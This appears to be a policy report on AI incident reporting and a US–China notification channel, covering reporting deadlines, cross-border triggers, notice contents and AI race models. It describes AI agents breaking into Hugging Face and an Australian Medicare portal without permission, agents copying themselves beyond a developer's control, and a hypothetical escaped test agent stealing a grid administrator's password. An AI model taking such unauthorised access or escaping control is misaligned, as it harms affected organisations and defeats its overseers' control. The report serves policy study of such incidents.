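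In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover much of what happened at Hugging Face without requiring an injury or proof of deception.

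### When the deadline should start

A strong reason to start the reporting clock when an incident occurs is that logs usually record when the model acted, so the date does not depend on what the developer admits to knowing. The developer also cannot delay the deadline by avoiding a closer look.

A reporting deadline that runs from the end of an incident can be impossible to meet. For the attack on Hugging Face, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. A rule that an honest company can break before it knows the facts will probably lead to legal disputes about every late notice. It might also discourage developers from reporting old incidents that they discover by chance.

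The clock should therefore start when the developer learns of the incident, using New York's test of reasonable belief. Knowledge should include anything an employee, contractor or automated monitoring system has reported to the developer, so that managers cannot delay the deadline by staying uninformed. The notice should give the date the incident began and the date the developer learned of it, so that the recipient can ask about any long gap.

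This test will still cause arguments. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, but the outside investigators had agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. This leaves unclear whether the signs in May supported a reasonable belief that a reportable incident was under way. An official reviewing the case would need the May records to decide.

Most of the delay in these cases came before the developer knew what had happened. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began and issued a statement one day later. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the incident and another 10 to 40 to report it. A shorter reporting deadline would have helped in the Medicare case, but better monitoring would have saved more time in both.

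Governments can also shorten the first part by asking for information. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, and a home government could have asked every large developer to check its logs. The Health Regulations let the WHO make a similar request after an unofficial report. An agreement on AI incidents should give an affected state the right to ask whether a model from the other state was involved, and to get a first reply within 24 hours, even if that reply is "we do not know yet".

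A fast first message matters most when the damage is in China. The operator of a critical network there has one hour to report a large enough incident to the authorities. If an American developer has 24 hours to tell the US government, which then has another 24 to tell the Chinese government, Chinese officials could spend almost two days with a damaged network and no explanation. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for severe AI incidents, with a brief report soon after discovery and the details later. The US government could send China a similar brief report before it was certain an American model was responsible.

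### When an incident concerns another state

Most AI incidents do not concern foreign governments. If a model deletes files belonging to the company that uses it, the company and its regulator can deal with the damage. A trigger for notifying other governments needs at least one further condition, and three seem useful.

To meet the cross-border condition, an incident must be one that has harmed, or may have harmed, people, systems or data in another state. The nuclear accident convention has a similar condition, but radioactive material can be measured as it crosses a border, while data passes through many countries unnoticed. The affected person or organisation should therefore be in the other state, or the damaged system should provide a service there. Routing data through a state should not be enough.

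**The other state might mistake the incident for an attack.** Officials who find an intruder in a government network will consider whether a foreign state sent it. If the traffic comes from an American company's data centre, they have some reason to suspect Washington. The home government cannot know what its rival will think, so the agreement should name the systems where an intrusion always meets this condition, such as government and military networks, power, water, hospitals, finance and telecommunications. For other systems, officials would have to use their judgment. This condition can apply even if nothing has been damaged, which is the main reason to include near misses.

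One kind of serious incident is the spread of an AI system that its home state cannot stop. OpenAI can shut down agents that run on its own computers, but nobody can do so after someone steals a model's weights or after agents copy themselves to machines in several countries. Other governments then have to protect their own networks and need to know what to look for. Notice should come before any harm occurs, which SB 53's treatment of stolen weights does not allow.

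Criminal use of AI needs a limit of its own. People already use models in ordinary fraud and hacking, and a notice for each case would overwhelm any office. A break-in should count if the model was not told to carry it out, while an incident that a user planned should count only if it causes severe harm. The trigger could read:

> A developer must notify its home government within 24 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that (1) one of its models, released or not, has entered or damaged an outside system without the owner's permission and without an instruction to do so; (2) one of its models has materially contributed to death, serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, regardless of who intended it; or (3) someone has stolen the weights of a frontier model, or a model is running outside the developer's control. The home government must notify another state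 within a further 24 hours if the incident has affected or may affect that state, could be mistaken there for an attack, or is spreading and the home government cannot stop it. Incidents during tests are included. Giving notice is not an admission of fault.

The last sentence follows the European Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal describes this position in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but adds that it remains to be seen whether it will hold in practice. Between rivals, the assurance may be even less reliable, since no court would enforce it.

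The Medicare case fits fairly clearly if the agents entered the portal without permission. It concerned a public service in another country, and Australian officials could have suspected a foreign government. The notice would have been due in Canberra within 48 hours of OpenAI's discovery in August. But an agreement between only the United States and China would not have required one, because the affected state was Australia, not China. The two governments could also agree to notify third countries, or each could make separate arrangements with its allies.

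The Hugging Face case is less clear. The company is based in New York, but developers worldwide, including in China, use its platform. In the first days, it was uncertain whether the attackers had taken customers' data. Because the draft covers incidents that "may affect" another state, Washington would have had to send a notice before that question was settled, and could have withdrawn the concern in a later update. If the draft required a confirmed effect, Washington could have waited for the investigation's findings.

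### How serious is serious enough

A low threshold lets staff in both governments practice writing, translating and checking notices for small incidents before they have to do it in an emergency. It also gives early warning, because a minor intrusion may reveal an ability that could do serious damage elsewhere. At the August hearing in California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was no secret that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when SB 53 passed. A channel between governments with a similar threshold might go unused for years.

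Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only mass deaths and enormous losses, the government will learn little that it would not already know. They would require reports of loss of control and stolen models even when no harm results, and keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

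There are also reasonable arguments for a high threshold. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If frontier models caused two harmful incidents a year, and near misses were 300 times as common, there would be about 600 near misses a year, or nearly 12 a week. Officials might stop reading that many notices carefully. Each notice also exposes a failure by a company in the sender's country. A rival could leak the notice to embarrass the sender, or act on an early report that later proves wrong. Governments that expect this will interpret even a low threshold narrowly.

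These objections apply much more strongly to notices between states than to domestic reports. A domestic office can receive every case that meets the first part of the draft trigger, investigate it and discard the minor ones. Only cases that also meet a cross-border condition would go to another government. The 2026 record contains at least six cases from April to July, counting Anthropic's three organisations separately, or about 18 a year. A domestic office could manage that many, but the true number may be much higher because several cases came to light months afterwards.

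For practice, the two sides could exchange anonymous totals each quarter, including near misses that required no notice. California is already required to produce an anonymised annual report from January 2027, and New York will follow in 2028. The totals would show whether incidents were becoming more common without naming the companies involved. If one government reported no near misses in a year when its companies were running thousands of agents, the other could also ask whether it was looking for them.

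## The incident channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. It is the closest they have come to notifying each other about AI, but its main terms have not been settled.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After the two countries' leaders met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University.

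President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the official talks, but the two governments described the result differently. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. Trump mentioned "guardrails". Karson and Koh report these statements in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the think tank IAPS.

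By September the subject had shifted from proliferation to incidents. On 20 September, a few days before the two presidents met in Washington, Bessent proposed a notification system. The Chinese side treated AI as part of wider negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes candid and constructive exchanges during consultations on economic and trade issues.

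The White House announced the agreement on the evening of 25 September. According to its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries also established a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese foreign ministry used nearly the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so the AI channel is apparently separate from that work.

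Both statements promise to establish the channel, but neither obliges a government to use it. Neither sets a date, defines an incident or names an office. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The word "serious" implies a threshold, which the September wording did not. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

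The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, published in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The United States had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

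The American version therefore comes mainly from remarks the next day. Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

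The two versions overlap on human control and little else. The Chinese account does not include the guardrails or a specific rule for military decisions. Neither the Chinese account nor these reports of what Trump and Bessent said mention the incident channel. Nine days before the meeting, Bessent had described the channel as agreed, so its absence does not mean that either government has dropped it. It is unclear whether the presidents' conversation counted as the exchange on AI that they had promised for November.

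Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AI will have to compete with trade for time there, because Reuters expects the planned tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January, to be left for that meeting. A one-page document naming two offices and defining an incident would take little of the presidents' time, but their officials would have to agree on it beforehand.

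### Why the agreement covers only incidents

The September agreement leaves out training runs, capability findings and releases. The two governments' positions on competition suggest why.

The US government wants to protect its lead. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A notice about a large training run would show Beijing how much compute an American company was using and roughly when to expect its next model. American companies also do most of the largest runs, so Washington would give away more information than it received.

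China objects to safety rules that would stop it from catching up. Its government argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, supports stronger communication about major AI incidents but does not want every aspect of AI governance treated as containment.

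On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If Beijing announced a company's training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, Washington would probably ask where the company got the chips and might use the answer to tighten its controls. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Many Chinese officials would see advance notice of training runs as part of that plan.

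Incident notices are easier to accept because either country could be the victim. Karson and Koh argue that roughly equal concern about the risks is the best protection against bargaining over participation. A government that sees the channel as a favour to the other side can demand something in return for taking part, as China has done with earlier arrangements. If both governments expect to need the channel, neither gains much by refusing to take part.

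Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gave a more pessimistic explanation on a panel that VOA covered. He said China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. He thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices goes a little further, but a government can explain how it tests models without disclosing what it found.

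### The proposed triggers in a power-grid case

Several researchers have proposed what should count as an incident. A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare their proposals.

Suppose engineers at a Chinese electricity company find an AI agent in the software that balances supply and demand on a regional grid. It has copied files and obtained an administrator's password, but has not changed any settings. Its traffic comes from an American data centre. The agent escaped from a test at a US developer, but on the first day neither government knows this. The reverse could also happen, with a Chinese agent in an American grid.

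The IAPS definition, by Karson and Koh, describes an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". It leaves out slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. Karson and Koh would also leave "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other channels.

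The agent in the grid has behaved unexpectedly, and it could cause a blackout. But nothing has failed yet. An American official could say that changing one password is not a large-scale response, and a Chinese official could reply that the company must now inspect every control centre in the region. The definition has no numerical threshold or list of systems that would settle the argument.

The exclusion could also cause a problem if Chinese officials conclude on the first day that the US government sent the agent. They may treat the case as adversarial and not use the channel, just when an American explanation would be most useful. The word "clearly" helps, because an event that nobody has investigated is not clearly adversarial. The agreement could add that an accusation alone does not exclude an incident.

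Karson and Koh propose three tiers that determine when and how the two sides use the channel. They draw on the distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. In the grid case, a routine exchange about how agents break into networks would be information sharing, the first message about this agent would be a report, and any joint work to remove it would be a response. The two sides would use the channel to share technical facts, not to exchange intelligence or argue about who was to blame.

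**Unauthorised access.** Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This covers the grid case immediately, without anyone having to estimate the damage or establish intent. But it also covers trivial cases, such as an agent getting into a restaurant's booking page. It might also miss access to a control network that is not connected to the internet, which an agent could reach through a supplier's software update.

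Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on incidents that cause grave physical or economic damage. He gave VOA the example of a hospital forced to close after an AI system accidentally attacked its computers. If only such incidents were notifiable, neither government would have to notify the other until the damage had occurred. Officials would have few notices to read, but the first might arrive when the other government was already considering how to retaliate.

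**The Brookings–Tsinghua scenarios.** Brookings and Tsinghua have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. In September 2026, two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published recommendations for avoiding accidental conflict. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She divides incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. The escaped test agent belongs in the first category, but if an ordinary customer had set up the agent to monitor electricity prices and it had got into the grid's systems without being told to, the incident would fit neither category. Sisson also wants both leaders to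 learn quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure.

Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, red lines around nuclear systems, and protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He is concerned that automated systems on both sides could escalate an incident. In the grid case, the Chinese company's defensive AI might respond by attacking the American server. The data centre's own defences could then treat this as a Chinese attack and strike back before anyone had read the first alert. With a hotline, one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

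| Proposal | The agent has changed nothing | The agent has caused a blackout | It has changed nothing, but China blames the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karson and Koh | Arguable | Covered | Excluded if the attribution is clear |
| Triolo | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Chan | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Sisson | Covered if the agent came from AI research | Same, with quick contact between leaders | Covered if China treats it as a deliberate attack |
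| Jiang | Covered, by military hotline | Covered, by military hotline | Covered, by military hotline |

Triolo's trigger works best for a first message if the agreement limits it to a list of systems where a break-in could look like an attack. Engineers can establish unauthorised access from logs within hours. The IAPS definition is more useful afterwards, when the governments have to decide whether an incident needs a larger joint response.

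### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China already have two direct lines: the Beijing–Washington hotline, which dates from 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, which dates from 2008. Neither has worked well in a crisis. The defence link requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, which is too slow to warn of an agent already inside a power grid.

Karson and Koh list four cases in which the lines failed:

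| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered |
| 2001 | Collision of US and Chinese military aircraft near Hainan | Calls on the same hotline went unanswered |
| 2022 | Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House | China left the defence link dormant and cancelled several other military dialogues |
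| 2023 | Chinese balloon over the United States | China left the defence link dormant |

Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, attributes this partly to how the Chinese bureaucracy works. In an article that Reuters cites, she wrote that junior officers have little freedom to act and that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". If she is right, a faster phone line will not help much, because Chinese officials will still wait for that decision before they answer.

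Karson and Koh would keep the channel away from the armed forces, since military contacts are especially likely to suffer when relations worsen. On the US side, the State Department would run it with technical help from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could take the lead. Karson and Koh expect Cyberspace Administration officials to be able to pass a message to technical experts without first sending it up the political chain.

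Freeman's account gives some reason to doubt that last expectation. Civilian officials in Beijing answer to the same leadership, and Karson and Koh accept that no US–China channel is immune to political shocks. An agreement could reduce the problem by settling in advance what staff may send without permission. For example, it might allow a duty officer to confirm receipt and report that specialists were checking. Jiang's military hotline could more directly reach the people who order a counterattack, but it would have to overcome both the hierarchy Freeman describes and the habit of suspending military contacts.

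The channel would also carry routine messages. Regular exchanges keep staff in practice and reveal a breakdown in the channel before a crisis. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a separate IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue based on this idea. The two countries would use it to agree on shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, some of them military.

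Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. The record is more mixed, since China cancelled the agreement's meetings in 2022 as part of its response to Pelosi's visit. Regular meetings are a convenient target because everyone notices when they are cancelled. Low-level test messages between duty officers may be less likely to be cut off, since stopping them would send a weaker public signal.

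A narrow scope gives each side fewer reasons to stop answering. It may also make the earlier failures a less reliable guide to whether this channel would work. In all four crises, the dispute was over what one of the governments had done. An agent's escape from a private company's test would not cause that kind of dispute, as long as the other government believed the explanation. Triolo thought that the channel could remain useful when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

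### The missing company reports

Even if both governments answer the channel, they need information to share through it. Lee and Hedlin argue that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently provide that information.

In the United States, two bills on the subject, an AI incident reporting bill and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of AI-related breaches, cyberattacks and other incidents. But the force is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations enforceable. The government also has little capacity to check what companies tell it. Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, about a sixth of the almost $90 million its British counterpart receives. Yet American developers released 59 notable AI models last year,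 compared with one from British developers.

China faces fewer political obstacles to new rules. The Cyberspace Administration recently required traceability, safety tests, controls on how models behave and protection against loss of control. But the government lacks a single specialised body with a mandate for AI safety. Lee and Hedlin suggest that the Cyberspace Administration define what companies have to report and how, while technical institutes develop and validate the tests. For the United States, they want mandatory testing of frontier models and outside auditors whom an industry body or government agency selects and pays, so that companies cannot choose their own.

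Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped, and that poor information on either side could cause confusion. They would start the channel anyway, because setting it up will take time and AI risks are growing quickly. The grid case partly supports them, since Chinese officials could use the channel to ask about the agent even if no company had reported anything. But without a federal reporting law, the US government would depend largely on its developers' cooperation to get an answer within hours.

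## What a notice contains and what it reveals

Neither government's statement in September 2026 specified what a message about an AI incident should contain, and there is no agreed form for notices about training runs or capability findings. A drafter has to weigh each piece of information separately, because a fact that reassures the recipient may also help it compete, spy or attack.

### The fields of three notices

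Every notice needs a reference number, the name of the sending office, the time of sending, a contact who can answer questions, and a line stating whether it updates an earlier notice. The reference number should be random. If the company used its own internal numbering, the recipient of a notice about "run 41" would learn that there had been 40 others.

For a training run, the notice could have these fields:

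| Field | Reassurance for the recipient | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company is running it, not a military laboratory | Which company to spy on |
| Start date | Explains why a data centre suddenly draws more power | When the site is busy, which helps it estimate the finish date |
| Compute of the largest single run | Shows whether the run is unusually large | Roughly how much computing power and money the company has |
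| Expected total compute | Shows that a small pretraining run does not hide a large project | How the company divides its effort between stages |
| Country or region | Lets the recipient match the notice to a site it has noticed | Where to aim an attack, if the location is precise |
| Purpose | Says that the model is for general commercial use | Very little |
| Later status: finished, paused or abandoned | Explains why a site has gone quiet | Whether the project is in trouble |

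The stated purpose is the easiest field to fill in and the least reliable. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, so even an honest statement that a model is commercial does not rule out military use. The notice should leave out the number of chips, the model's size, its training data and the expected finish date, because the recipient can judge without them whether a run is unusually large. The location can be as vague as the ocean quadrant given in a notice of a submarine missile launch.

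A notice of a capability finding is shorter:

| Field | Reassurance for the recipient | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Area and listed level | Tells it which danger to prepare for | That the ability exists and is achievable |
| Reached, or not ruled out | Shows how certain the developer is | How far the developer's tests have got |
| Date of the conclusion | Shows that the sender did not hold the notice back | How recent the advance is |
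| Test settings | Shows whether the developer tested the model without safeguards | Some of the methods that bring out the ability |
| Who has access | Shows that the model is contained | Whose accounts to attack |
| Planned release, as a range of dates | Gives time to prepare defences | The launch schedule |

For cyber findings, only the area, level and date should be compulsory. The notice should not describe any software flaws the model has found. Bommasani and colleagues recommend telling the people who can fix a vulnerability before disclosing it more widely, and those people are usually software maintainers, not foreign ministries.

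A notice about an incident needs more detail, because the recipient may have an intruder in its networks. Karson and Koh suggest basing a shared form on the OECD's reporting framework, the AI Incident Database and a harm framework from the research centre CSET. An urgent notice also needs information that helps the recipient stop an attack.

| Field | Reassurance for the recipient | What a rival learns |
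|---|---|---|
| When it began, and when the developer learned of it | Shows whether the sender reported promptly | How good the developer's monitoring is |
| Systems affected | Tells it where to look | Which intrusions the sender knows about |
| Network addresses, file names and other traces | Lets engineers find and remove the agent | How to recognise the developer's tools in future |
| The model's instructions and the safeguards in place | Helps it distinguish an accident from an operation | How the developer tests its models |
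| Whether the model is still active | Tells it how urgently to act | Whether the developer has lost control |

The field for instructions and safeguards is more useful to a foreign official than a statement about what the model intended. Much of the press, for example, described the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that the models were following their operators' instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that nobody had reliably enforced a limit.

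### What two figures give away

Suppose a notice says that a company will start a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 March 2027, and gives no other technical detail. A foreign analyst can rearrange the hardware formula for training compute:

chips × days = compute ÷ (useful operations per chip per day).

An Nvidia H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day, so the run needs about 8.8 million chip-days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $420 million. The notice does not reveal how the company divides the chip-days between chips and time:

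| Chips | Length of run | Finish date |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 176 days | 24 August |
| 100,000 | 88 days | 28 May |
| 200,000 | 44 days | 14 April |

If the analyst has also read in press reports that the company's largest cluster has 100,000 chips, they will expect the run to finish around 28 May. Utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, so the actual date could fall between 10 May and 26 June. If the notice had included the finish date, the analyst could have worked out the number of chips.

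If the company usually releases a model three to six months after pretraining ends, the launch should fall between 10 August and 26 December. A rival could use even this wide range to plan its own launch. The estimate could be wrong, though, because chips twice as fast as the H100 would halve the length of the run, and the run could fail or the company could extend it.

The notice reveals much less about the model itself. By the rule of thumb for pretraining, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP fits either a model with one trillion active parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens of text or one with two trillion trained on 25 trillion. The notice also does not show how good the model will be after reinforcement learning.

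### Enough openness to check, but not to attack

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states so often fail to agree on arms limits that would save them both money. In its model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. The first state can either open itself to monitoring or stay closed, leaving the second to rely on its own intelligence gathering. Monitoring makes a violation easier to detect, but can also reveal secrets that would help the watching state in a war or an arms race. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

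A simplified case shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state gains 3 units by cheating undetected and loses 2 if it is caught. If p is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when

3 × (1 − p) ≤ 2 × p,

which means that p must be at least 60%. Now suppose that inspections good enough for more than a 50% chance of detection would also show the inspecting state how to attack the bases it visits. No level of inspection then satisfies both sides. If better equipment raised the safe limit to 70%, any level between 60% and 70% would work.

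Something like this happened in the negotiations on medium-range missiles in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials eventually concluded they could not accept them either. The two sides reached agreement in 1987, after the Americans devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

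A notice doesn't restrict any activity, so the violation to detect is a false or missing notice. It also reveals much less than a factory inspection would. But Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reporting as a form of monitoring and warn that it can allow "unintended inferences", such as the finish date in the example above. The danger depends on what other secrets are kept at the same site. A data centre's location is less sensitive if the centre only trains commercial models than if it is also used for an intelligence agency's work.

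The same notice can also disadvantage one side more than the other. In a country with a free press and privately owned facilities, much of the information in a notice is already public, so a Chinese notice might reveal more than an identical American one. But during the Cold War, American officials believed that their country's openness already put it at a disadvantage, and some may feel the same way about AI.

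### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

A notice could also do harm by leading a rival to cut corners on safety, even if it helps no one carry out an attack. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so safety slows it down. The team with the highest score always wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

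A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

How much safety teams choose depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3 and full enmity. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level within its lead of 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. But if the weaker team's capability is only 0.3, the lead is 1.2, so the leader can choose full safety, and making capabilities public lowers the risk from 25% to zero.

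Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Companies know a good deal about their own work, so a notice moves them from the fourth column towards the fifth. The race becomes more dangerous in two rows, stays the same in one and becomes safer in the last. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information generally increases the danger, except when enmity is low and the range of capability is narrow. They also note that secrecy can prevent the trust that rivals need for an agreement.

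The assumption that the highest score always wins matters a great deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a chance of winning that depends on the lead:

chance that the leader wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. When m is low, luck matters more, so even close rivals gain little by giving up safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, this happens once m passes 6. Even in such races, openness may add little danger. If the leader always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the risk at about 49% for the same enmity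 and μ, whether information is public or private.

It is hard to say whether frontier AI is a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one and progress is predictable, which describes much of the work on large AI models. But both papers assume a single prize, whereas AI companies release one model after another and their rivals soon catch up. A notice about compute reveals capability only roughly, while a notice of a capability finding is much closer to the public information that the two papers model.

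A large gap may not always be safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same line of work finds that a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) strengthens the case for openness by modeling how rivals respond to each other over time. In the model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Each company will hold back if it expects the other to notice and retaliate when it speeds up. If progress stays hidden until release, a company can build a lead first. For example, if safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, a company that races unseen for six months while the other keeps pace with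 safety gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies keep holding back only if the hidden period is short enough, so they can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress.

In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that sees its rival stop can safely stop too, and slow news can keep both racing until disaster. But faster news also gives each company less to lose by waiting for the other to stop first. So at middling levels of trust, moderately faster detection can undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once, and only still faster detection restores it. A notice that a company has paused a run should therefore be passed on quickly.

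Experimental evidence is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour. These findings came from exploratory analyses, and the game put only the players at risk, not a wider public.

### Four ways a notice could backfire

**A notice could speed up the recipient.** In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, pushed the delayed American programme forward, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who cannot accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Notice of a new capability is more likely to cause this reaction than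 notice of an ordinary training run, because it proves that the capability is possible.

**Theft and sabotage** are more direct dangers. A thief who knows when a run will finish knows when the weights will be most worth stealing, and a saboteur can use the site and start date to disrupt the run while it is under way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Fudenberg and Koh describe this threat as including the destruction of data centres.

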